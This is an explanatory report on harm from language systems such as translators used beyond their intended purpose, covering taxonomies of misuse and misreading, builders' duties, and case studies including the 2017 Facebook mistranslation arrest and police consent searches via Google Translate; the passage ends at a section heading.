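# Harm from language systems used outside their intended purpose, and what builders owe when misreadings are foreseeable

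## Intended use, misuse, accident and misreading

A language system is software that takes in human language and produces more of it, such as a translation app, a speech-to-text program or a chatbot. Builders usually release a system for some purpose, and other people then use it for something else. A housing office might use a translation app made for tourists, or someone might ask a chatbot about chest pain. This is usually harmless, but sometimes it hurts someone, who may never have used the software. Lawyers, engineers and AI researchers have tried to classify these events and work out who should have prevented them, but they use the same words in different ways.

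### Parties and terms

This section distinguishes four parties. The builder is the company or group that makes and releases the system (EU law uses the word "provider"). The deployer is the organisation or professional that puts it into use, such as a hospital or a police force. The user operates the system or reads its output. An affected third party is someone harmed by the output of a system they did not choose to use, such as a person whose letter a stranger has machine-translated. Third parties are easy to forget because they receive no warnings and are not party to any contract.

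The same company can be both builder and deployer. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) points out that OpenAI both builds and deploys ChatGPT. If OpenAI built a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI would be the builder, the insurer the deployer, and the insurer's customers the users.

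Intended use is the use the builder states or advertises. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, ties the term to the information that comes with a product or, if there is none, to generally understood patterns of use. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2021), in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, also count promotional and sales material. On that reading, a builder cannot advertise a translator for business contracts and then exclude contracts in the small print.

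An out-of-scope use is one the builder has ruled out, for instance in a model card, a description the builder publishes with the model. Ruling out a use does not prevent it, as when hospitals adopted the transcription model Whisper despite its maker's warning.

Misuse is deliberate when the user aims to cause harm or knowingly accepts it. Harm is accidental when nobody involved aimed at it. Whether the user broke the builder's instructions is a separate question. For example, a tenant might know that an app's terms exclude legal documents but use it to translate a lease anyway because a human translator costs too much. The tenant has ignored the terms on purpose but only wants to understand the lease, so any resulting harm is still accidental. CEN and CENELEC make much the same distinction. In their vocabulary, foreseeable misuse can be intentional as long as the user acts in good faith,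 and use in bad faith is "abuse".

Some medical-device standards set this boundary differently. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes one that classes gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information as "abnormal use", along with sabotage, which would put the tenant in the same category as a saboteur. The institute gives the example of a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms because they distract people.

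A misreading occurs when someone takes an output to mean or prove something it does not. It can happen even when the system makes no error. Suppose an employer puts a job applicant's foreign-language reference through an app, gets stiff but accurate English, and wrongly concludes that the referee can barely write. Misreading gets worse when the output is a fluent error, one that reads naturally but is wrong, because nothing in the prose gives the reader a reason to check it. Readers of translations are badly placed to catch such errors, because people who can check a translation against the original seldom need one.

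### Two ways of sorting harm

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is one of the largest meetings in AI research. Having begun to ask for statements on the broader impact of papers a year earlier, NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist meant to bring such questions into the writing of the paper itself. In its guidelines for 2022, NeurIPS asks authors to think about three situations:

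- people use the technology as intended and it works correctly;
- people use it as intended and it gives wrong results;
- harm follows from "(intentional or unintentional) misuse of the technology".

The wording is still in use. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) reprints it in its attached checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language technology conferences, has a version that covers benefits as well as harms.

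The list is useful because it includes harm that can occur even when a system works correctly. Its last item is weak, since it puts a fraudster and a confused tenant in the same category.

Hoffmann drew six "mechanisms" of harm from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection based on press reports, and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three mechanisms involve intent. In harm by design, the builder makes the system for a harmful purpose. In misuse, only the user means harm. In an attack, someone subverts the system itself. The other three are unintentional. AI failures include errors, malfunctions and bias. In failures of human oversight, people who should catch a bad output let it through. In integration harm, a working system does damage because it does not suit its setting.

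A translation app can illustrate every category. Suppose the builder advertises it for signs, menus and everyday letters, and its terms rule out legal documents.

| What happens | NeurIPS split | Hoffmann's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Tourists read menus with the app, correctly, and local interpreters lose income | Intended use, works | Integration harm |
| The output for a menu leaves out peanuts and a diner falls ill | Intended use, wrong result | AI failure |
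| A restaurant employee, told to check the app's menus, approves them unread, and the peanuts go missing again | Intended use, wrong result | Failure of human oversight, on top of an AI failure |
| An employer takes stiff English for a referee's poor writing | Unintentional misuse | Integration harm, or failure of human oversight |
| A tenant relies on the app for a lease and misses the notice period | Misuse, and arguably "intentional" | Integration harm, or AI failure if the output was wrong |
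| A fraudster writes fake rental offers in ten languages | Intentional misuse | Misuse |
| An intruder tampers with the app so that translated invoices show his bank account | Intentional misuse | Attack |
| The builder made the "translator" in order to record its users' conversations | Intended use, works | Harm by design |

Oddly, the spying app lands in the same NeurIPS box as the honest menus, because the builder intended the spying and the app works. Hoffmann restricts "misuse" to malice and has no mechanism for unintentional misuse. She mentions students who do their homework with AI but sets them aside. The tenant and the employer therefore have to go under integration harm or failed oversight, though neither fits them well.

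Academic lists of language-model harms separate misinformation from malicious use. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas. These include "misinformation harms", in which a model gives false or misleading information, and "malicious uses". Another area covers conversation with human-like systems, which may lead people to overestimate what the software can do. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024) took this list as its starting framework and describes misinformation risks as arising "without malicious intent of the user".

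Later work mostly keeps the division. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) separates malicious application from harm in downstream uses such as high-stakes decisions. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, tags each one as intentional or unintentional. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, distinguishes malicious use from malfunction and from wider systemic risk.

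The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For intentional risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists measures such as checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use. For unintentional risks, it lists better accountability and analysis of why a system failed. Neither set does much about a misreading. The employer would pass any customer check, and an engineer looking for the failure would find that the translation was correct.

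### Why the categories leak

Each scheme assumes that somebody can say what a system is for. That is easy for a traveller's translation app, but a general chatbot translates, drafts letters, explains rashes and writes code, and its builder advertises most of these uses. Under the fallback in the ISO/IEC definition, intended use includes generally understood patterns of use, so a habit that millions of people share starts to look like an intended use even if nobody planned it. A builder that sells a system for nearly everything will struggle to call any particular use a misuse, though it will also struggle to test every use. Hoffmann observes that general-purpose models are especially easy to misuse because they do so many things well, and that developers struggle to anticipate every use.

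The other problem is that one event can fall into several categories. In the lease example, the tenant uses the app for something its builder excluded, the output drops a "not", and the tenant takes the fluent English for the landlord's promise. This combines an unplanned use, a system error and a misreading. Removing any one of them would probably have prevented the harm, so everyone involved can blame someone else.

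Hoffmann recounts how the testing organisation ETS used voice-recognition software to detect people who had sent a stand-in to the English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom had to pass. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They agreed on more than half of the flagged tests and called the rest questionable. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. Hoffmann classifies this as failed oversight, though she also calls the software flawed. It could equally be called a misreading, because the reviewers seem to have treated a flag as evidence, when a flag from a system that flags nearly everyone is very weak evidence. The test-takers were affected third parties who had not chosen the software and had no part in checking it.

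In her random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI failure, but the totals for the six mechanisms do not add up to 200 because several can contribute to one incident. For 48 incidents she could not tell harm by design from misuse, since outsiders usually cannot see which model was involved. She describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm in the middle. A builder's conduct is hardest to judge there, because the harm was foreseeable but nobody wanted it. When she had trouble deciding between harm by design and integration harm, she assumed the harm was unintentional unless she had evidence otherwise. That rule is sensible, but it favors her conclusion that most incidents are unintentional.

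Written descriptions of risks are also hard to sort. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, had a language model classify risks that human coders had already classified by hand. One entry described an ideal system that people use for a purpose its creators did not intend. The human coders had put it under system safety and failures, while the model put it under malicious actors and misuse. Rao and colleagues declined to call this an error, and they seem right, because the entry describes neither malice nor failure and so fits neither category.

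### What a builder can foresee

Foreseeability might help settle who should have prevented an event when the type of event does not. Foreseeing a use means expecting it, not necessarily wanting it. The builder of the travel app wants tourists to use it to read menus. A careful builder also expects that some people who have moved abroad will use it to read a lease, because the app is free and they have a deadline.

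ISO/IEC define "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the usual phrase, as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, old people and people with disabilities. Makers of machinery already work with the idea, and KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a German note on machine safety, urges standards writers to consider it alongside intended use. The EU has since defined the phrase in law for AI.

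The word "reasonably" in "reasonably foreseeable" means that a builder need not imagine every strange thing a person might do. CEN and CENELEC tell standards writers to consider experience with the same or similar products, accident reports and what they know of common human behaviour. More uses therefore become foreseeable over time. A use that surprised everyone in the first month is predictable after the tenth complaint, and a builder may learn about it from a competitor's accident.

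Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely heavily on the better model and suffer more when it fails. They offer no experiment to support this, but it sounds right for translation, since people are unlikely to sign a lease based on an app that produces gibberish every other sentence. If so, a builder that improves its translator should expect more overreliance and can't treat the improvement as a full solution to it.

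Builders write down very little of this, judging by the roughly 461,000 model cards that Rao and colleagues collected from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were just the site's unfilled template. Overreliance and loss of human agency made up 0.6% of the risks that builders did mention, compared with 7% in a collection of risks that researchers had identified and 2% in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up 4% of builders' mentions, 17% of researchers' and 22% of incidents.

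These figures need some care because many of the cards come from individuals who adapted somebody else's model, and a company may foresee a good deal that it does not publish. The 2% is probably too low, since the database depends on what journalists report, and Hoffmann notes that the effects of overreliance in education, for example, rarely appear as a single incident. So the gap between what builders mention and what happens could be wider for overreliance than measured.

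### Six possible duties

Professional codes and product-safety practice together suggest six duties for a builder that can foresee a use of its language system, though no single document covers what such a builder should do.

1. Anticipate uses. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC, advises makers to consider foreseeable consumer use "(and misuse)". The 2018 code of ethics of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, asks members to consider effects on everyone whom a decision touches, which brings in third parties.
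2. Test for them. Practice with consumer goods includes trials of simulated use, in which the maker studies how people handle the product. For the travel app this would mean trying leases as well as menus.
3. Design against misreading. ISO/IEC put safer design at the head of their list of ways to reduce risk, before protective devices and before information for the user. A translator could display the original beside the output, mark doubtful words, or translate the result back so that the user can look for errors.
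4. Warn. CPSC tells makers to eliminate risks, guard against them or warn of them. A warning is usually the cheapest of these, and it does nothing for a third party who never sees it.
5. Monitor. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), the ACM code calls for frequent reassessment of risk where nobody can reliably predict how a system will behave later. NeurIPS lists mechanisms for monitoring misuse among the possible mitigations.
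6. Correct or withdraw. Under the ACM code, people responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as possible. Xconomy reports that the code also urges firms to refrain from marketing some products whose ill effects they cannot reduce. Guidance from CPSC (2020) on designing for human users runs all the way to recalls.

These duties can be applied to a real case by asking whether the builder expected the use, tested it, designed for it, warned about it, monitored for it, and acted once it knew. A builder can do well on some of these and badly on others. Warning without monitoring is a likely combination because warning costs less.

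People disagree about whether builders owe all six. None of these documents binds the maker of a chatbot. CPSC describes its list as best practices and suggestions, and NeurIPS tells authors that answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not grounds for rejection. When CPSC circulated draft guidance on human factors, lawyers for manufacturers objected in Retail Consumer Products Law (2018) that plaintiffs could use it against a maker even after blatant misuse of a product with obvious risks, or where no design could have prevented the accident. *The Misuse of Product Misuse* (2019), a law review article co-written by a CPSC commissioner, takes the other side, and its first part is about "victim blaming".

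CEN and CENELEC hold that makers generally need not design for abuse, and they treat any use that the user fully knows to be unlawful as abuse, however predictable it is. Taken literally, that would excuse a chatbot's builder from considering fraud at all, which is hard to accept when malicious use accounts for over a fifth of recorded incidents. They make exceptions for some areas, such as security, and a system that writes persuasive letters in any language probably belongs among them.

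There are also practical objections. Hoffmann writes that a safeguard that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably stop it from writing some innocent ones too. She also reports that explanations attached to an AI's output, which designers often add to curb overreliance, have made it worse in some studies. So a builder that wants to design against misreading may not know how. A builder that has let anyone download its model cannot monitor how people use the copies or recall them, so it cannot carry out much of duties five and six unless it thinks about them before release.

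*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, treats builder and user as both responsible when the user unknowingly misuses a system. This general principle leaves open how to divide the blame when the user did what the builder had good reason to expect. The division matters in court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a death, part of the company's defence is that the user misused the product.

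## The 2017 arrest over a mistranslated greeting

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself on Facebook with a short greeting in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as a threat, and Israeli police arrested him. He had not chosen to use the translator. The police had used it much as any Facebook user would, to find out what a stranger had written. The case is therefore useful for asking how far a builder is responsible for what its users could be expected to do.

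### What happened, and who confirmed it

The photo, dated 15 October, showed the man smiling beside a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the occupied West Bank. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, writes that police assumed he was planning an attack because of the translation and the bulldozer, a type of vehicle attackers had used before. They realised their mistake while interrogating him and let him go.

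Most of the details come from one newspaper, the Israeli daily Haaretz. An AFP story in Arab News, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), separates Haaretz's account from what the police said. The police confirmed that they had detained a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement through his Facebook page, and that the suspicion was false. Haaretz reported that the greeting was translated as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account. The police spokeswoman said they released him "immediately", but Haaretz said it took a few hours.

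Facebook confirmed the translation error. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* quotes Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in the company's language technologies group. He said that its systems had "made an error", apologised to the man and his family, and added that Facebook had "taken steps to address this particular issue". The claim that police relied on the mistranslation alone rests on Haaretz's reporting, though the police gave no other reason for suspecting him.

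Nobody has explained how the post reached the police. The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* mentions that somebody notified local officers and that Israeli security services frequently monitor Palestinians' accounts, but it does not connect the two.

### One Arabic word

AFP could see no resemblance between the Arabic for "good morning" and either translation, which is less puzzling given that the man did not use the textbook phrase. Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log examined a screenshot of the post in their discussion under *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). The caption was a single word, roughly *yisabbihhum*, which means "may He make them spend the morning". It seems to be short for a colloquial blessing, "may God make them spend the morning well", and one reader took it to be Levantine dialect.

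Magid writes that one letter separates the greeting from "hurt them". Haaretz instead quoted Arabic speakers as saying that the "English transliteration" Facebook used was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". A transliteration spells a word in another alphabet, and translating Arabic into Hebrew should not need an English one. The blogger suspected that people had misunderstood the computer's mistake.

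Facebook's statement gives no cause, so the explanations that Language Log's readers offered are all conjecture:

- The software swapped one letter and read "may he slaughter them". One reader objected that it would then have printed "slaughter" and not the milder "hurt".
- It dropped a letter, which leaves a word that can mean "hurt", for example in medical contexts.
- It chose a rare dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack by morning". The reader who found this sense had never heard of it before, and compared the choice to taking "Can you draw them?" as a question about disembowelment.
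- It went from Arabic to English and then from English to Hebrew, as systems often do when they have little text that pairs the two languages directly. Some meaning could have changed on the way.

The dropped letter is probably the best of these explanations because it directly accounts for "hurt", and translating through English could then account for the harsher Hebrew. Only Facebook could confirm whether this is what happened.

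Another reader put the word into Google Translate and got "Become them". This was also wrong, but it probably would not have led to an arrest, because an officer who read it would have had to ask somebody what it meant.

### Why the software shows no doubt

Facebook had replaced Microsoft's translation software with its own in 2016, according to Gizmodo, which does not describe how the new system worked. The standard method by then was becoming neural machine translation. Engineers train a neural network on millions of sentences paired with human translations. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the translation one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it gives every fragment in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence *x* and on the fragments it has already written. The probability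 of a whole translation *y*, made of fragments *y₁* to *yₙ*, is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

A search procedure then looks for an output with a high total. The network learns from the earlier fragments which words tend to follow which in the target language, so its output reads naturally, and a bad translation can read as well as a good one. When the source gives little guidance, the network still produces ordinary sentences from what it learned about the target language.

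The caption gave the translator little context. It was a single word, in a dialect form that may have been rare in the training text, and a text translator does not use the accompanying photo. Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* notes that Arabic's many dialects make it particularly hard for translation services and that mistakes are common. Systems that build words from fragments or single letters can also confuse an unfamiliar word with a familiar one that is spelled almost the same way.

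Suppose a network gave "hurt them" a probability of 40%, gave "good morning to them" 35%, and spread the rest over other phrases. The reader would see only "hurt them", displayed just like a translation with a probability of 99%. A builder could show the probability, but this would help only partly, because it is the model's own estimate, and a model can give a high probability to a wrong translation when the dialect barely appeared in its training data.

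Fluent mistranslations can mislead even specialists. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In a call for harder tests, WMT (2025) warned that a fluent error among seemingly perfect translations "may be seriously misleading" and that average scores can hide it. The people who score these systems can check the original, but a reader who knows only the target language will probably take good Hebrew or good English as a sign of an accurate translation. That would explain why "hurt them" persuaded people when "Become them" probably would not have, though this is an inference from what such readers can see, not an experimental result.

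### What language models changed

Much translation now comes from general language models, for which translation is one of many tasks, but dedicated services are still widely used. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for over a billion users. It also cites experts who warn that the more natural the output sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter.

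Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2017. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems on texts picked for difficulty. Professional annotators judged the output in 15 language pairs, and human translations made the top group in only six of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task. Builders have since replaced the 2025 models, probably with better ones.

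It is harder to say whether a current system would translate the worker's caption correctly. The WMT texts were originally in English, Czech or Japanese, not Arabic, and Hebrew was not among the target languages. The organisers aimed for passages of about 100 words, which supply context that a one-word caption lacks. They also found that the best systems still struggled with non-standard input. An earlier study, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), deliberately tested 25 language pairs without English, including Arabic to French but not Arabic to Hebrew. These tests would have provided little evidence about how well a system translates a Palestinian's post for an Israeli officer, although that is a fairly obvious use of a translator.

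Language models have also brought new kinds of error. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes test sets that a translation software team built partly from failures that its developers, its post-editing staff and a customer had encountered. In some cases the model had added text with no basis in the source. In others it had put a chatty phrase before the translation, such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:". Readers will probably recognize that such a phrase isn't part of the original, but they may not notice an invented detail in the middle of a paragraph.

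### Where "33 to 60 per cent" comes from

*AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, 2026) opens by stating, without qualification, that language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%. This alarming figure has spread widely, but if it held in everyday use, every second or third translation would contain a hallucination, and people would surely have noticed.

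The figure comes from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Tianjin University and Alibaba. Good models hallucinated almost 0% of the time on older tests, so the researchers wanted a test that those models would fail. They took about four million English sentences and had four commercial models translate each sentence into one of 11 languages, which gave 16 million translations. Three other models searched these for hallucinations. Professional linguists then checked the translations that at least two of the three had flagged, and confirmed 5,435 failures, or about one for every 3,000 translations.

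Wu and colleagues tested 17 models on the source sentences behind those failures. The models hallucinated on between 33% and 58% of the sentences, apart from one small model that reached 84%. These results are useful for comparing models, and they show that sentences that cause one model to hallucinate tend to do the same to others. They do not measure how often people meet hallucinations in ordinary use, because the test contains only sentences that had already caused a failure. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, an account in the translation trade press, at least kept the researchers' description of the test as one meant to "stress-test" models.

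One in 3,000 is also an inexact rate for ordinary use, since the searching models may have missed some failures. Wu and colleagues also measured the rate by text length across the large collection and found it was highest, at about 0.24% or roughly one in 400, for texts under 50 characters, the length range of the worker's six-letter caption.

Only some of the errors read well enough to be hard to catch, though Voss says this of the errors in general. The test covers four kinds of failure: leaving the text untranslated, using the wrong language, repeating words endlessly, and adding information. Using the wrong language accounted for about two-thirds of the failures from two of the four original models, and a reader who asked for Portuguese and got Spanish would usually notice. Added information is the dangerous kind, as when the Chinese translation of a sentence about getting a TV box for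 upstairs added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a shopping site.

The system translated "good morning" as "hurt them," an error that fits none of the four kinds well. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this test and still make the mistranslation that led to the arrest.

Better data for catching fluent errors is starting to appear. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark hallucinations in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs. A builder could use such data to train a detector and withhold doubtful translations, which would help an officer more than a small gain in average translation quality.

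### Two recent cases

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, had used Google Translate since 2020 to subtitle its English-language international channel online, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK viewers* page. On 10 February 2025, the channel reported China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. Some of the Chinese subtitles used China's name, "Diaoyu Islands", for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. NHK ended the service the same day and announced this two days later, according to a Jiji report in the AI Incident Database's *NHK Terminates AI Translation Service After Geopolitical Naming Error* (2025).

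Calling this a translation error is a bit misleading. "Diaoyu" is the usual name in Chinese text, so a system that generates likely Chinese text will tend to use it. It was the wrong word here because it made NHK, a Japanese broadcaster, seem to take China's side in a territorial dispute. A Yomiuri headline in the AI Incident Database says that NHK held the AI system responsible. But NHK had deployed the service and run it for about five years, and it knew far better than Google which place names it had to get right. A fixed list of names would probably have prevented the incident. NHK did withdraw the service quickly, and a machine-generated summary, OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error* (2025), says that NHK was considering a system of its own.

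Canada's federal translation bureau has already built a French and English translator, trained on the bureau's own eight-billion-word archive. The bureau had become alarmed that public servants were pasting potentially sensitive material into free online translators, Reevely and Hemmadi (2025) report in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*. By September 2025 the prototype's users included the federal police, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025). The Government of Canada announced deployment across the public service the following June, in *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

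The bureau has been unusually explicit about what the tool is for. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* lists documents in which errors could be serious, such as laws, Cabinet papers, contracts and safety advisories. It approves the tool for informal emails, chat messages and the minutes of internal meetings. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* requires a professional translator to review anything high-impact, including text for the public or for ministers. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) told staff that the tool may make errors. The presentation gives an example in which "Bin" became "Poubelle", a rubbish bin. Presumably the writer meant another kind of bin, and the single word gave the software too little context.

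In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported "a ton" of errors in the tool's first six months. That is hard to interpret without knowing how much the tool had translated. iPhone in Canada's *Federal Government Expands GCtranslate AI Across All Departments* (2026) put the total at more than 300 million words by June, so even one error in every 10,000 words would mean more than 30,000 errors. The number that got past a reviewer into a document somebody acted on matters more than the total. Morrison's *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that the bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who leave. If reviewers are among them, the main safeguard for important documents will weaken as the volume of machine translation grows.

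The 2017 arrest also shows a limit of sorting by type of document. An informal greeting is about as harmless as text gets and would belong with the chat messages on the approved list, but this one became high-stakes because of who read it. Canada's public servants have an advantage over the Israeli officers because many of them know enough of both languages to spot a bad translation.

### Facebook and the six duties

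Facebook both built the translator and deployed it on its own site. It evidently meant the feature to help people read each other's posts, and a police officer who uses it that way is hardly misusing it. The officers went wrong when they treated the output as evidence. Nothing suggests they knew the translation was false, so this was accidental harm, not deliberate misuse.

Facebook should have anticipated that police would read translated posts. Gizmodo notes that the Israeli army monitored Palestinians' social media, and that Facebook advertised features to help authorities prevent terrorism. Facebook could also have predicted that some greetings would be mistranslated, though nobody could have predicted this particular one. As an invented example, suppose security services read ten million harmless posts in translation, and the software turns one in 100,000 of them into a threat. That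 produces 100 false threats. If the same services also come across ten real threats, the false ones outnumber them ten to one. Searches for something rare typically produce this kind of imbalance.

Facebook did not say in its statement whether it had tested the system on everyday Levantine Arabic. The design did little to discourage a misreading. A link under the translation invited readers to rate it, but those who needed the translation couldn't check it against the original. Facebook could have withheld low-probability translations of very short posts, or at least those that contained violent words. Users would have lost some correct translations, including of real threats, but an officer who saw only Arabic would have had to find someone who could read it. None of the reports mentions a warning beside the translation, though one might have made the officers pause.

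The ratings were a weak form of monitoring. One of Language Log's readers complained that Facebook had translated a standard Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" from Hanukkah at least until Passover, with no effective way to report it. If this one user's recollection is accurate, Facebook had already had months of public trouble with greetings in the region. The company did better on correction, since it apologised within days and said it had acted. But it promised a fix only for "this particular issue", and said such mistakes might happen from time to time. The statement Gizmodo printed does not mention police use.

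Most of the blame still belongs to the police. They had the power to arrest, and they could have taken a minute to ask an Arabic speaker to read one word. Facebook bears a smaller share because it presented a guess as fact to readers it knew included the authorities. The same problem arises when officers use translation apps to ask people for consent to a search, though in those cases the police choose the software.

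## Translation apps in police searches and asylum files

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search a car, police generally need the driver's consent, a warrant, or probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. When the officer and driver share no language, the officer may ask for consent through a translation app, and the case can then depend on how the app translates one verb. If a judge later decides that the driver did not validly consent, the judge can suppress the evidence, so prosecutors cannot use it at trial. Suppression hearings have produced unusually detailed records of how officers use translation software and how it fails.

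### A question at a Kansas roadside

At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, whose car had a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish. According to the federal district court's opinion in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (D. Kan. 2018), Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora came from El Paso, was visiting an uncle and had borrowed his girlfriend's car. After Cruz-Zamora mentioned $7,700 in cash, Wolting typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed to his own eyes and then to the car. Wolting said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go". He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine in the car.

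Google Translate turns "Can I search the car?" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" English uses "search" both for searching a car and for searching for one, but Spanish uses different verbs. *Buscar* means to look for, so the Spanish sentence means something like "Can I look for the car?", and Google Translate turned it back into English as "Can I find the car". In *USA v. Pavel Leiva*, Judge Bauer (2016) summarised evidence from three experts who said that the right verb for going through a car was *revisar* or *registrar*.

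Two professional interpreters testified in Kansas. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording of the stop, said that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in quite those words. Sara Gardner, who reviewed the audio and video, counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he seemed to repeat a question about his licence as "Do you have a driver for the license?" Gardner accepted that he could guess what this meant, but she thought a tool that made him guess was unreliable. She also testified that the software could not take context into account. That claim is too broad, but the five-word request to search the car gives the software little context and doesn't indicate that a police officer is asking a driver at a roadside.

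The patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody kept a record of what Wolting typed or what the app displayed. Just before the apparent consent, Cruz-Zamora said that something was in front of the car and that he was going to look for it, seemingly confused by the word *buscar*. Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora answered with several words of assent. The judge, Carlos Murguia, could not tell what question Cruz-Zamora had answered, or whether he was granting a request or obeying what he took for a command. The prosecution had to prove that the consent was unequivocal, specific and intelligently given, and Murguia held that it had not done so.

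Prosecutors argued that even if the search was unlawful, the evidence should be admitted because Wolting had relied in good faith on Google's mistake. American courts sometimes admit such evidence when the mistake was someone else's. The prosecutors added that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter either. Murguia rejected the argument. He thought an officer might reasonably use the app to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially with better options available. Wolting had conceded that a live interpreter would be more reliable, though he also testified that he had not known he could get one.

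The prosecutors' point about interpreters has some merit, but an interpreter who hears "search the car" can ask the officer what he means and notice that the driver looks lost. She can also testify afterwards about what she said.

### Unused forms in Pennsylvania

The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, observed that such disputes had started to appear in Fourth Amendment cases. One of them began in December 2018, when the Pennsylvania state trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only a few words of English. The two men passed Hoy's phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. If either man paused before finishing a sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate. It left many of Carmenates's answers untranslated and rendered part of one as "see a bear for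 the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". (A large toy bear was lying on his luggage.)

Hoy had Spanish consent forms in his patrol car but used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said "sí", and later testified that he thought Hoy just wanted to see it. Hoy then pointed, without speaking, at a black duffel bag, which Carmenates opened. Hoy found about 39 pounds of marijuana in the bags.

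In *Com. v. Carmenates*, Judge Dubow (2021) of the Superior Court of Pennsylvania, writing for the court, upheld the suppression of this evidence. Hoy knew that the app made mistakes, yet he left the form in his car and chose a vaguer word than "search". The trial judge had also faulted Hoy for, among other things, making Carmenates stand in the cold without a jacket and never telling him that he could refuse. An earlier panel of the same court had found the consent valid, but the court withdrew that decision and then reheard the case.

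Google could have improved its handling of "search" in the Kansas case, where Wolting asked a clear question and the software changed its meaning. Even a perfect translation would not have clarified Hoy's question, because the word "see" was vague to begin with.

### Why other courts accepted the app

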